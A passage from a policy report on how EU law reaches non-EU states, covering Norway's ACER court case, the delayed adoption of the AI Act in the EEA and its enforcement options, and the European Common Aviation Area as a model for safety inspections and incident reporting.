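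No to the EU (Nei til EU), a movement with roots in the 1972 and 1994 referendums in which Norwegians rejected membership, sued the state to stop the government from putting the energy package into effect. It argued that the package surrendered Norway's independence in energy to ACER. On this view, ESA is only a go-between, and Norway has handed power to an EU agency in which it has no vote.

Nei til EU argued that the transfer was intrusive enough to need three-quarters of the votes under Article 115, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *The ACER case*. The organisation's *Norwegian Supreme Court to rule on unconstitutional transfer of sovereignty* adds that the constitution's text contains no exception for transfers "of a lesser degree", although the Storting has relied on one for decades to approve supranational EU rules. Nei til EU also argued that ACER's decisions could indirectly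 affect Norwegian electricity prices, according to the law firm Hjort.

Article 26 requires the Storting to consent to important treaties, but it doesn't mention transfers of power. The exception for small transfers grew out of practice, so critics can fairly complain that parliament has largely set the limits on its own ability to avoid a three-quarters vote. But requiring that majority for every small transfer would be awkward, because 43 members could then stop Norway from taking part in routine supervision of banks or power lines. Article 115 also might not allow a direct transfer to ACER at all, because it covers only organisations that Norway belongs to.

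The government argued that the transfer was limited enough for a simple majority. The design supports this, since ESA holds the powers and uses them towards a regulator rather than the public, and Norway helps choose ESA's College. But the argument depends on ESA making its own decisions. If ESA always signed what ACER sent, the opponents would be right that ACER held the power, even if a simple majority was legally enough.

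The state first argued that the courts should not hear the case because the organisation had no specific legal claim, and two lower courts agreed. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Norway allowed the case to go ahead. The court's *No to the EU may bring an action against the State* refers to Article 89 of the constitution, adopted in 2015, which confirms that courts have the power and duty to review whether applying a law is constitutional.

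The Borgarting Court of Appeal ruled on the substance in December 2022, and No to the EU appealed. Chief Justice Toril Marie Øie sent the appeal to the full Supreme Court in March 2023 (Supreme Court of Norway, *New case for the plenary of the Supreme Court*, 2023). On 31 October 2023, five years after the vote, the court held that the Storting had acted in accordance with the constitution (Supreme Court of Norway, *The ACER case*, 2023).

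One issue before the court was the significance of gradual transfers of authority, which matters well beyond energy. Each new EU law can give ESA one more modest power. The Storting can approve each of them by a simple majority, so the total may be large after thirty years even though no single vote seemed to need a three-quarters majority. The judgment settled the dispute over the 2018 vote, but it did not give the Storting general permission to approve later laws in the same way, and each of those laws may give ACER, EBA or some other agency more to do.

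Icelanders had a similar argument. Iceland has no power cable to any other country, and opponents of the package feared that it would force the country to accept one. *Legal analysis third energy market package* (2019), published by Samorka, the Icelandic energy industry's association, concluded that neither ACER nor ESA, acting in its place, could decide whether a state should license a new cable. This also answers part of the Norwegian worry about prices, because the Norwegian authorities still decide whether to license more cables. But existing cables connect Norway to European prices, and ACER's work affects how companies use them.

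### The energy laws still outstanding

The political dispute continued after the Supreme Court's judgment. In January 2025 the Centre Party, a largely rural party opposed to EU membership, left Jonas Gahr Støre's Labour-led government over three directives from the EU's fourth energy package. In the opinion piece *EUs fornybardirektiv*, Harper (2026), a lawyer at No to the EU, says that a general time limit for handling licence applications was especially controversial. The government had said that the renewables directive would not require a change in the rules on time limits, but Harper complains that it now plans a two-year limit for both power plants and grid projects.

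The three directives concern renewable energy, energy efficiency and buildings rather than ACER's powers. The Centre Party objected to the rules themselves, so sending decisions through ESA could not have saved the coalition. That draft-and-adopt procedure can resolve complaints about which institution decides, but not objections to the law itself.

With the Centre Party out of government, some of the blocked laws moved. Later in 2025 the EEA Joint Committee (2025) adopted decisions on energy efficiency and on the energy performance of buildings. The laws closest to ACER did not. In May 2026 the EEA Council still listed twelve energy acts as unresolved:

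| Subject | Outstanding acts | EU adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity market regulation and directive | 2 | 2019 |
| New regulation on ACER | 1 | 2019 |
| Rules against manipulation of wholesale energy markets | 1 | 2011 |
| Technical codes for gas networks | 4 | 2014–2017 |
| Technical codes for electricity networks | 2 | 2016–2017 |
| Amendments to the gas directive | 1 | 2019 |
| Financing mechanism for renewable energy | 1 | 2020 |

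Serbia and Moldova are ahead of Norway in adopting three of these acts, the two on the electricity market and the one on ACER, which they already have in national law through the Energy Community. They want to join the EU and need access to its power market, whereas Norway already trades power with its neighbours and has less to gain from adopting the acts quickly.

Inside the EU, ACER now works under a 2019 regulation, but the EEA Agreement still contains the 2009 one. ESA can adopt ACER's drafts only where the Agreement gives it the power to do so. Any new power in the 2019 regulation therefore does not apply in the EEA EFTA states until the Joint Committee incorporates it. The method works only for powers those states have already accepted.

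Norway will not accept these soon, because its freeze on the electricity market rules also covers the new rules on ACER. Energi og Klima reports that Støre and his energy minister, Terje Aasland, justify the delay by citing high and unstable European power prices. No to the EU raised a similar worry in court, where Støre's government was defending the 2018 vote. Officials drafted conclusions for the EEA Council's meeting on 17 November 2026 that call for rapid progress on the energy backlog.

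## The AI Act in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway's government wants the AI Act, but the Act is still outside the EEA Agreement more than two years after the EU adopted it. One obstacle is that the Act gives the European Commission powers over AI developers that it cannot exercise over companies in Norway. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are negotiating with the EU over how to adapt those powers. This is the only current attempt to bring frontier AI duties into an existing treaty community.

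### How Norway missed its date

The Commission did not mark its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. EU governments added that label in the Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group also judged the Act relevant in autumn 2023. This history comes from a ministry note, last updated in December 2024, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. The ministry found the Act relevant and acceptable, apart from matters outside the EEA Agreement, such as police cooperation, border control and security policy. The Act's provisions on law enforcement may therefore not apply in Norway through the EEA, but this exception does not affect the frontier duties.

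Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance promised to move quickly so that Norwegian rules would not diverge from the EU's. In March 2025 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, announced that a Norwegian AI law should take effect from late summer 2026. Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU", she said in the ministry's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). The government chose Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, to coordinate supervision. On 30 June 2025 the ministry sent out for consultation a draft law that would make the AI Act apply as Norwegian law, according to *Høringssvar*, a reply from the technology companies' association TEK Norge.

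Norway still had no AI law in late summer 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported on 2 August that Tung had told the news agency NTB the government hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but that progress depended partly on the talks with the EU about adaptations. The EU's new rules on labelling AI-generated content began to apply that day, but not in Norway. Tung pointed out that Norway's general laws on privacy, crime and copyright already cover AI.

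The EU had also just amended the Act, so the Norwegian draft needed changes. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that Torgeir Micaelsen, who had by then taken over as minister, opened a consultation on the changes on 30 October. According to the government's note of 12 November, published by Europalov, the Act was still not in the EEA Agreement and Norway had no final date for its own law. Almost 29 months had passed since the EU adopted the Act. The crypto-assets regulation, which also needed new powers for ESA, became part of the Agreement just under 25 months after its adoption.

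Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because the Joint Committee has been getting faster. According to the EEA Council, it incorporated 245 acts between 1 January and 18 May 2026, compared with 194 between 1 January and 8 May 2025.

Even if a bill comes in spring 2027, the Joint Committee will still have to agree on a decision, and Norway will make its acceptance conditional on a vote in the Storting, because the Act requires changes to national law and costs money. The Storting could in theory pass the AI law before the Joint Committee acts. But if it copied the chapter on general-purpose models word for word, the law would name the European Commission as enforcer, and the Commission would have no authority to enforce it in Norway.

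Norway could still be on time for some of the Act's requirements, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems and the last requirements now take effect in August 2028. But Norway is already more than a year late on the frontier duties, which have applied in the EU since August 2025.

Iceland and Liechtenstein, whose consent Norway needs, took part in the EEA Council's meeting on 27 May 2026. Liechtenstein sent its foreign minister, and Iceland sent the top official in its foreign ministry. In its conclusions, the Council stressed the importance of bringing the AI Act into the EEA Agreement, according to Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for Norwegian members of parliament. All three governments have therefore endorsed the aim, but not a date. Once the Act is in the Agreement, it will apply automatically in Liechtenstein, but not in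 Iceland or Norway. Liechtenstein would still need authorities to supervise AI systems.

In Norway, a fast-working expert group will separately assess what AI means for the country's fundamental security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026), a press release of 13 November. Security policy lies outside the EEA Agreement, so the government can probably act on the group's advice without waiting for the Joint Committee.

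### The powers that need adapting

Only the adaptation text can change the Act's wording for the EEA EFTA states. In its 2024 note, the ministry identified two sets of powers that need such a text: the Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models, and an EU body's power under Article 75 to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The ministry considered the Article 75 power a transfer of authority. The Digital Omnibus has since widened that power, so the parties have more to adapt than they did in 2024.

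The ministry's 2025 consultation paper set out the principle behind this. EU institutions cannot make decisions that bind people or companies in Norway, and the adaptation text has to deal with that. *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the response from the welfare agency Nav, repeats the principle. Nav told the ministry that it could not see how the sanctions would work for a general-purpose model from a Norwegian provider, and asked what would happen if a Norwegian public authority developed one.

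Neither of the government's published notes contains an answer to Nav or a preferred solution. The government withheld part of the 2024 note's assessment from the public, and in November 2026 the ministry was still assessing which adaptations were needed.

Another smaller gap concerns fundamental rights. One of the Act's four kinds of serious incident is an infringement of EU law that protects these rights, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights isn't part of the EEA Agreement. The ministry notes that the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all three states, so an adaptation could refer to the Convention instead.

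The Norwegian government expects the Commission's procedural rules for evaluations and fines to have little effect in Norway, because few or no Norwegian companies provide general-purpose models. That is a reasonable forecast of fines on Norwegian companies, but most models Norwegians use come from abroad. If the Commission orders an American company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, the model could stay on sale in Norway unless the adaptation text extends such orders to the EEA EFTA states or lets another body issue a matching one.

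Norwegian companies are also more likely to be complainants than defendants. Under Article 89, a company that builds its own product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider is breaking the rules. The Commission must hear the complainant before it closes a fining case that began with a complaint, and it can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. A software company in Bergen that depends on an American model would benefit from these rights, so the adaptation text should specify where it can complain.

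### An access demand and a fine in Oslo

Suppose a company in Oslo trains a model with systemic risk and sells it across the EEA. The AI Office finds the company's safety documents inadequate and wants access to the model, including its weights, so that experts can test it. The tests reveal a breach, and the AI Office wants the company fined. Under the Act as it stands, the Commission could already demand access and impose a fine because the company sells in the EU. There are three main ways to adapt these powers to the company's Norwegian operations.

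| Arrangement | Who signs the access demand and the fine | Which court reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| Current position, for sales in the EU only | European Commission | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |
| ESA adopts AI Office drafts | ESA | EFTA Court |
| The Commission acts directly in Norway | European Commission | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |
| A national authority acts | Nkom | Norwegian courts, which can ask the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion |

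Article 110 of the EEA Agreement makes the Commission's fines on companies enforceable in Norway, but only if the Commission imposed them under the Agreement. The AI Act isn't currently part of the Agreement, so if the Oslo company refused to pay, the Commission would have to collect the fine from any assets the company had in the EU.

**ESA adopts AI Office drafts.** This would extend the draft-and-adopt method already used in finance and energy. The AI Office would write the demand, with its reasons and a deadline, and ESA would sign it and send it to the company. Experts working for the AI Office could then carry out the tests, so ESA would never have to store a copy of the weights. That would be good for security but would leave ESA with little independent basis for judging the experts' findings. The adaptation text would have to specify who hears the company's objections to a particular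 expert.

If the tests showed a breach, the AI Office would draft the fine and ESA would impose it. The EFTA Court could cancel the fine or change the amount, and Norwegian authorities could collect it under Article 110. In finance and energy, EU agencies write the drafts. Here they would come from the AI Office, which is awkward because the office is part of the Commission, and the two-pillar system treats the Commission as ESA's equal.

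Delay would matter most in an emergency. If ESA took a week to consider an interim measure, a model that the Commission had already taken off the market in Sweden would still be on sale in Norway. For frontier AI, a deadline of a day or two would work better than the usual "without undue delay".

Opponents might not accept ESA's signature as a safeguard either. In 2013 the EU changed its procedure for state aid cases to let the enforcer demand information from companies and fine those that refuse. In the EEA the enforcer would be ESA, and Norway's government did not ask the Storting to approve the change until 27 March 2026. Nei til EU opposes it because ESA could fine Norwegian companies and municipalities, which would have to fight their cases in Luxembourg at greater cost. That cost is a fair objection for a small municipality but a much weaker one for a company that can afford to train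 a frontier model. But Nei til EU's wider complaint about giving up sovereignty would apply to AI as well.

Direct enforcement by the Commission would be fastest, because one decision could take a model off the market in all 30 EEA countries on the same day. Companies throughout the EEA would also face the same enforcer and the same court. But direct enforcement conflicts with the ministry's principle that EU institutions cannot bind companies in Norway, and no Norwegian judge sits on the court that would review the decisions.

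The Norwegian constitution makes direct enforcement even harder. Because Norway doesn't belong to the EU, the government would have to argue, as it did over ACER, that transferring the power to the Commission was "of limited significance". It could point out that Norway has few model providers, so the Commission would rarely use the power against anyone there. But the argument would be difficult to sustain when a foreign institution could demand a company's most valuable secret and impose heavy fines.

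**A national authority acts.** Giving the powers to Nkom would raise the fewest constitutional problems. Nkom already expects its supervision to cover general-purpose models indirectly, when a company builds one into a product. Evaluating the model itself is much harder. Nav estimated that at least twelve Norwegian bodies might supervise AI in their own fields and warned that this would make it difficult to build enough expertise. Nkom would need specialists for a job that no national authority in the EU has, and the cases they would handle might never arise.

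Appeals would also be a problem. The ministry proposed to build on an existing appeals board for electronic communications. According to Nav, that board currently hears complaints only from consumers and very small companies. A dispute over access to a frontier model's weights would be very different from those cases.

The energy rules suggest a compromise in which the AI Office would write a draft, ESA would turn it into a decision addressed to Nkom, and Nkom would give the order to the company. A Norwegian authority would then still take the final step. But this would add a step to a procedure that may have to work within days, and the company might have to challenge the order in Norwegian courts while the EFTA Court reviewed ESA's decision.

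Draft-and-adopt seems the most likely outcome because it fits the ministry's principle, it leaves the technical work with the AI Office, and officials have used it for more than a decade. But this is an inference from how the EEA has handled other laws, and the parties may be discussing something else.

### The Digital Services Act as a guide

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, in October 2022. National authorities enforce most of it, but only the Commission can enforce the extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can fine the companies that run them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The DSA therefore raised much the same problem for the EEA as the AI Act, almost two years earlier.

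The three states had not solved this problem for the Digital Services Act (DSA) by late May 2026, more than three and a half years after the EU adopted it. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told the Storting that month that getting the DSA in place as soon as possible was a priority. The EEA Council's conclusions named it alongside the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies that the Commission also enforces itself. Central enforcement may well be the reason all three are delayed, although the Storting's summary of the conclusions does not give a cause or say who would supervise the platforms.

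The progress report for the same meeting separately lists important unresolved files. The list includes long-running disputes over energy and genetically modified food, but none of the three digital laws. The parties may therefore see the negotiations over these laws as slow but ordinary, which would be a better sign for the AI Act than a place on that list.

Once officials settle the DSA, they will probably reuse the solution for the AI Act, as they reused the finance template for crypto-assets. A shared template could let all three laws proceed at once, but all three may have to wait until the parties agree on it. Even with that template, the AI Act's adaptation text would need its own rules on who may hold model weights and how to protect them, because platform supervisors examine data and algorithms but don't normally need a copy of something a thief could run on another computer.

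### Faster adoption or an exodus

Supporters of quick adoption mostly cite trade. Two-thirds of Norway's exports go to the EU, and more than 400,000 Norwegian jobs depend on the EEA Agreement, according to Regjeringen's *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (2026), the government's yearly programme for European affairs. A Norwegian company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the AI Act whatever Norway does, so different rules at home would only add to its work. For this reason, Abelia, a technology business association, wants Norwegian law to stay as close to the EU's as possible. *Høring* (2025), a joint consultation reply from the press organisations Norsk Presseforbund, Norsk Redaktørforening, Norsk Journalistlag and Mediebedriftenes Landsforening, also supports harmonised rules.

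The public seems to agree. In a survey by the engineering firm Ramboll, some 70% of Norwegians wanted strict AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus*. The right-wing Progress Party also wants AI laws compatible with those of Norway's allies. Juristforbundet, the lawyers' association, urged the government to join the Council of Europe's AI convention as well, though that would not introduce any of the frontier duties.

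Critics worry about the AI Act's effect on companies that are too young to export. Ingvild Strand von Krogh of Abelia told Computer Weekly that several early-stage companies were looking towards Britain, where regulation is lighter and capital easier to find. Christopher Hof of TEK Norge recalled that when the EU's data protection law was introduced, fear of fines held back innovation. His association accepts the AI Act in principle but wants regulators to put more effort into helping companies than fining them.

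An unnamed figure close to the industry argued that Norway should have deliberately used the EEA's slowness to give companies up to two more years to develop products at home. Under this approach, companies would have adopted the EU's rules once they were ready to sell there. Norway's delay has already given them much of that time.

The departures that Computer Weekly describes are weak evidence that the AI Act drives companies out. Gelato, one of Norway's best-known start-ups, said it was moving to escape Norwegian taxes, and it chose Sweden, where the AI Act already applies. The robotics company 1X also blamed taxes when it left for Silicon Valley. Two other companies fit the critics' case better. Cognite, which makes industrial software, wanted faster growth outside Europe's regulated market, and Consigli, a construction AI company, moved to Britain to be somewhere more open to innovation.

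Bram Timmermans, who co-authored an industry survey at the Norwegian School of Economics, doubts that the Act will make much difference in Norway. He said most Norwegian AI companies develop applied systems for industries such as oil, shipping and fish farming, and few work on the underlying technology. His point is even stronger for the frontier duties, which are generally triggered by a training run that a start-up serving fish farms could not come close to affording. The critics object mainly to the rules for high-risk systems, and Norway could bring in the frontier duties without adding to the burden on companies that develop applied systems.

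## Aviation safety inspections and occurrence reports beyond the EU

Frontier AI duties require both inspectors who can judge a technical product and a channel for reporting near-disasters. The Energy Community offers little guidance on either, but aviation offers much more. Under the European Common Aviation Area (ECAA) agreement, six Western Balkan partners (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia) have committed to applying EU aviation law, accepting EU inspections and collecting reports of safety incidents. All six also belong to the Energy Community.

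The EU first negotiated a text in 1996 with ten candidates for membership, according to the European Commission (2006). Governments signed a much simpler version in June 2006, but it entered into force only on 1 December 2017 because every EU member had to ratify it. Some parties applied it provisionally before then. Kosovo did so from 10 October 2006, according to its Civil Aviation Authority in *Rregullore nr. 07 2017* (2017). Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia signed as partners and have since joined the EU. Norway and Iceland are also parties, but the EEA Agreement still governs their relations with the EU.

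### The safety laws on the list

The agreement originally listed 45 EU acts, nine of them on aviation safety (*Multilateral Agreement between the European Community and its Member States*, Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2017). Three of these come closest to the frontier AI duties. A 2002 regulation set up the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and common rules for certifying aircraft. A 1994 directive requires independent investigation of accidents, to prevent future ones rather than assign blame. A 2003 directive requires states to collect reports of "occurrences", events that endanger an aircraft or would if left uncorrected.

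An annex of standard adaptations makes these acts work outside the EU. "Community" becomes "European Common Aviation Area", and "Member States" includes the partners. The AI Act's references to risks "at Union level" would need to be adapted in the same way. In two articles of the accident directive, "all other ECAA Contracting Parties" replaces "the Commission", so EU members and partners owe these duties to each other, unlike the duties in the part of the Energy Community's treaty that extends EU law.

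The EU has since replaced all three acts, so the list needs regular updating. The Joint Committee, which represents all the parties, decides unanimously unless it agrees to use majority voting for a specific issue. It replaced the whole list in December 2008, as the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2008) records. In October 2025 the Commission circulated a new draft at a meeting in Skopje, according to Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority (2025). That was the committee's fourth meeting, although the agreement had been in force for almost eight years and requires at least one meeting a year.

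Updating can be simpler with a single neighbour. The EU has a separate aviation agreement with Moldova, and the EU–Moldova Joint Committee (2025) replaced that agreement's list by correspondence, with both heads of delegation signing on the same day. However, updating country by country can leave neighbours with different versions of the law.

The partners have less influence on new rules than the EEA EFTA states. When the Commission has to consult a committee of EU governments on a listed act, it must first meet the partners' experts once, normally with two weeks' notice. It must take "due account" of their advice, but they have no vote.

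### Market access in stages

The agreement makes the right to fly conditional on adopting EU law. Each Western Balkan partner passes through two transitional phases, and its airlines gain rights in each.

| Stage | What the partner's airlines may do | What the partner must do to complete the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Fly without limit between their own country and any point in the EU | Apply a short list of acts, including those on accident investigation and occurrence reporting; try to put the other safety laws into effect; make enough progress on state aid and competition |
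| Second phase | Also carry passengers between EU countries, on flights that form part of a service to or from home; have majority owners from the EU, which the first phase forbids | Apply every act on the list |
| Full membership | Fly any route in the area; set up branches and subsidiaries anywhere in it | Keep applying the rules |

An airline from Belgrade can thus fly to Vienna in the first phase. In the second, it could continue from Vienna to Paris and sell seats on that leg alone. With Serbia as a full member, it could fly between Vienna and Paris on a route that doesn't include Serbia.

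A partner that thinks it has met the conditions asks the EU for an assessment. The EU conducts the assessment with the partner, but it alone decides the result. If the partner fails, the EU recommends improvements, sets a period for making them and assesses the partner again. The agreement sets no deadline for completing either phase, and a state can stay in the first indefinitely.

The protocols entitle a partner to see the confidential part of EU aviation security law only when the second phase begins. An AI treaty could set a similar condition for sharing model weights or details of dangerous capabilities.

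None of the six had reached the second phase by October 2025, almost eight years after the agreement entered into force. Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority attributes this mainly to the non-aviation laws on the list, which originally included directives on package holidays, unfair contract terms, data protection and working time. A transport ministry can rewrite aircraft maintenance rules, but it needs other ministries and parliament to change labour law.

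One such law can delay a state for years, as Kosovo shows. In 2019 the European Commission found that Kosovo had met nearly all the requirements of the first phase but still had to deal with labour law, according to EX-YU Aviation News' *EU reports on EX-YU air transport* (2019). Six years later, Kosovo was still amending its labour and civil aviation laws to resolve two remaining issues. At the Skopje meeting, the Commission agreed to prepare an action plan setting out what the partners must do to advance.

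Weak incentives probably also contributed. The agreement lets airlines fly without limit between home and the EU from the start of the first phase, before the partner has passed any assessment. This is probably the most valuable right for a small country with many citizens working abroad. Passenger numbers between the EU and the Western Balkans rose from 17 million in 2023 to 20.2 million in 2024, while every partner was still in the first phase. Governments had little commercial reason to fight over labour law to gain the right to sell seats on routes within the EU, such as Vienna to Paris.

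A slow partner also limits its neighbours, because the more restrictive of two partners' protocols applies between them. If Serbia reached the second phase before Bosnia, routes between the two countries would still follow Bosnia's terms. More generous bilateral agreements can loosen these limits.

One of the original conditions was that partners be full members of the Joint Aviation Authorities. This group of European regulators disbanded in 2009, eight years before the agreement entered into force, so partners could no longer meet the condition literally. AI institutions may change just as quickly, so treaty drafters should be careful about requiring membership of a named body.

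### How EASA inspects a national authority

National authorities license most airlines, pilots and maintenance firms, and EASA checks how well they do it. EASA's *Standardisation* describes about 100 inspections in a typical year across the EU, involving around 40 EASA staff and 100 inspectors lent by national authorities. EASA also inspects Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and some other non-EU states that apply EU safety rules in specific fields. Officials who inspect another country's authority may later have their own authority inspected, which gives both sides a reason to be thorough but fair.

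EASA visits some authorities more often than others. Between inspections, it collects safety data from national and international sources and uses them to rate each authority in each field, such as crew licensing. The ratings help determine which authorities inspectors visit next and what they examine.

According to EASA, during a visit the team meets the authority's staff and usually also examines several of the companies they supervise. If an airline's maintenance records are poor, the authority has probably missed something. The team shares its preliminary findings before it leaves. Back at EASA, the team leader reviews the findings with other team leaders, who agree on their final wording and how serious each is for safety.

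The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 628/2013* (2013) governs the inspection process. It classifies non-compliance, from problems that mainly make standards uneven to immediate safety concerns. The inspected authority must propose corrective action, and EASA tracks each finding until it considers the problem solved. If an EU member does nothing, the Commission can take it to court, but the ECAA agreement provides no equivalent action against a partner.

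Each inspection of a partner covers one field. In February 2025, EASA examined Montenegro's licensing of flight and cabin crew and its medical certificates for the first time. In *Another successful control mission*, Montenegro's CAA reports a good result and further steps to take, but this is the inspected authority's own account.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's problems were more basic. In its 2022 assessment, which appears in EX-YU Aviation News' *EU reports on EX-YU air transport* (2022), the Commission described the country as "backsliding" on civil aviation. It cited EASA's view that the aviation directorate had a chronic shortage of qualified staff, which made safety oversight riskier.

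The EU has therefore paid for help as well as inspections. EASA's *The project in a nutshell* counts five EU-funded projects in which the agency supported the Western Balkan partners and Türkiye. So the agency helps train authorities it also inspects. That could make it reluctant to find fault, but few other bodies have the expertise.

Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority wrote the 2013 inspection regulation into Kosovo's law in 2017, but in October 2025 it was still asking for a place in EASA's forums. EASA expected to sign a working arrangement with it in 2026, like those it has with the other partners. Five EU members don't recognise Kosovo as a state, which probably explains part of the delay.

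### Checks on the aircraft themselves

Inspecting an authority takes months from preparation to final report, so aviation also has a much faster check. Under Article 11 of the agreement, inspectors in any party may board an aircraft from another party after it lands. They look at its documents, the crew's licences and the visible condition of the aircraft and its equipment.

These ramp inspections are part of a wider European programme. EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026) records 10,683 inspections by 48 states at 346 airports, covering 1,229 operators. Inspectors made 9,844 findings, about a fifth of them in the most serious of the three categories. The operators came from 143 states, so the totals are weak evidence about airlines from the Western Balkans.

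The partners' inspectors have also taken part, but to very different degrees. A European Commission table from before Croatia joined the EU in 2013 lists 358 inspections for North Macedonia, 140 for Serbia, 14 for Albania and 12 for Bosnia and Herzegovina. Findings per inspection ranged from about 0.2 in North Macedonia and 0.3 in the United Kingdom to 1.7 in Spain. These gaps may reflect which aircraft landed where, or how strict the inspectors were. Counts of AI incidents or failed evaluations would be similarly hard to interpret, since a country that reported many might simply be looking harder.

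### Emergency measures and disputes

If a party's aviation authority has serious concerns that an aircraft falls below international minimum standards, or that another party isn't maintaining those standards, it can take immediate measures on its own and then give the other authorities its reasons. If it keeps the measures in place after the reason for them no longer applies, any party can take the matter to the Joint Committee.

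The EU can also put pressure on airlines in two ways. Until a partner completes the second phase, the EU can respond to safety deficiencies by making an airline's permission to fly to the EU depend on a specific safety assessment. The original list also includes the regulation behind the EU's blacklist of unsafe airlines. Airlines restricted by either tool lose revenue at once and can lobby their own government. The Energy Community's sanctions instead take away a state's voting rights, which few companies would notice.

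Other safeguard measures take longer because a party must notify the others, consult them and normally wait a month before acting. The measures must also go no further than strictly necessary.

A dispute over what the agreement means or how it applies goes first to the Joint Committee. If the committee hasn't resolved it within four months, the disputing parties can refer it to the EU's Court of Justice for a binding ruling. The agreement treats these cases like disputes that EU members submit to the Court by special agreement, so both sides probably have to consent. Without a committee decision, a party can take safeguard measures for up to six months and can then leave the agreement immediately, rather than waiting the usual year.

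The partners have accepted more direct authority from EU institutions than Norway has in the EEA. Under Article 15, those institutions have the powers that the listed acts give them in cases affecting air services under the agreement, and only the Court of Justice can review the legality of their decisions. The Commission can also inspect aviation security in a partner state. The agreement has no second pillar and no equivalent of the EFTA Surveillance Authority. It is therefore a precedent for letting the Commission enforce the frontier AI duties directly, at least in states that hope to join the EU and are more willing to accept its institutions.

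### One report, from the cockpit to the shared database

Suppose the crew of a Serbian airliner mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below its assigned altitude. The controller notices and the crew climbs back. No other aircraft is nearby, but the same mistake on a busier day could cause a collision.

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 determines what happens next. It replaced the 2003 directive and formed part of a move towards a more proactive and evidence-based safety system, which the European Commission describes in *The European Aviation Safety Programme* (2022). If Serbia applies the regulation as an EU member would, the report follows this timetable:

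| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The captain reports to the airline | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| The airline reports to the national authority | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| The airline sends the first results of its analysis, if it finds a safety risk | 30 days after the captain's report |
| The airline sends its final results | Normally three months after the captain's report |
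| The authority sends the report to the European Central Repository, the shared database | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

The authority should know about the event within six days, and other countries' regulators should be able to see it a few weeks later. The EU's AI code allows only two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure. Aviation reporting is slower because most occurrence reports are used to find patterns rather than to direct an emergency response. Those involved in an accident or serious incident must notify the investigation authority without delay, through a separate channel.

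The controller has to report the event too. The captain therefore gains little by staying silent, and the authority can compare two accounts from people with different employers.

The regulation also protects people who admit mistakes. The national database must not contain names or other personal details, and authorities may not use reports to assign blame or liability. If a state learns of an unintentional breach only through a report, it must not bring proceedings, although national criminal law can override this. An employer may not punish a worker for what a report reveals. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

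The exception for criminal law is a weakness because pilots' protection from prosecution still depends on the country. A partner could copy the regulation word for word while its prosecutors treated reports as admissions of guilt, and pilots would soon stop filing them. EU officials would struggle to detect this from the legal text, though an unusually low number of reports might be a sign of it.

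The regulation itself requires EU members to share reports, but it applies to partners only through the agreement's list of acts. The 2003 directive on the original list already required states to exchange the safety information in their databases. The adaptations count partners as member states, so partners were to receive this information as well as supply it. Officials who handle confidential information under the agreement must keep it secret even after they leave their jobs.

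### What aviation had before the treaty

The ECAA built on decades of earlier work under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which gave governments a way to agree on international safety standards. Article 11 of the ECAA agreement refers to those standards. A ramp inspector can check a pilot's licence or a worn tyre against a written standard. Frontier AI has no comparable standard for how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release, so two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it passed.

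EASA also had national aviation authorities to inspect, whereas governments would first have to create authorities to oversee the frontier AI duties. Bosnia's staffing problems suggest this would be hard, especially since experienced model evaluators are probably scarcer than aviation inspectors.

Phased market access would be difficult to copy as well. An airline needs a government's permission to fly to another country, so the EU could offer access in stages. An AI company from any country can already sell a model in the EU if it complies with the AI Act. The EU would need a different reward, such as computing capacity or research funding, and the first phase of the ECAA shows the risk of giving most of it before the first assessment.

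Occurrence reporting in aviation depends on having many flights and more than one witness. An anonymous report about a missed altitude could concern any of thousands of flights, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so a detailed report could identify the developer even with every name removed. In many cases the developer would also hold the only complete logs, so there would be no outside witness, like an air traffic controller, to report what it left out.

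## How AI rules reach neighbouring states without a treaty community

A government outside the EU can benefit from the AI Act without signing anything. If an American developer tests a model more thoroughly because the European Commission requires it, people in Serbia who use the same model are safer too, and Serbia does not have to pass a law or hire inspectors. A treaty community is worth creating only if it adds something to this spillover and the other ways AI rules already cross borders.

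### The AI Act's own reach

Article 2 of the AI Act covers a foreign company's general-purpose model once the company places it on the EU market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count offering a model through an API, as a download or inside a chatbot app as placing it on the market. A developer can avoid the Act's obligations by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

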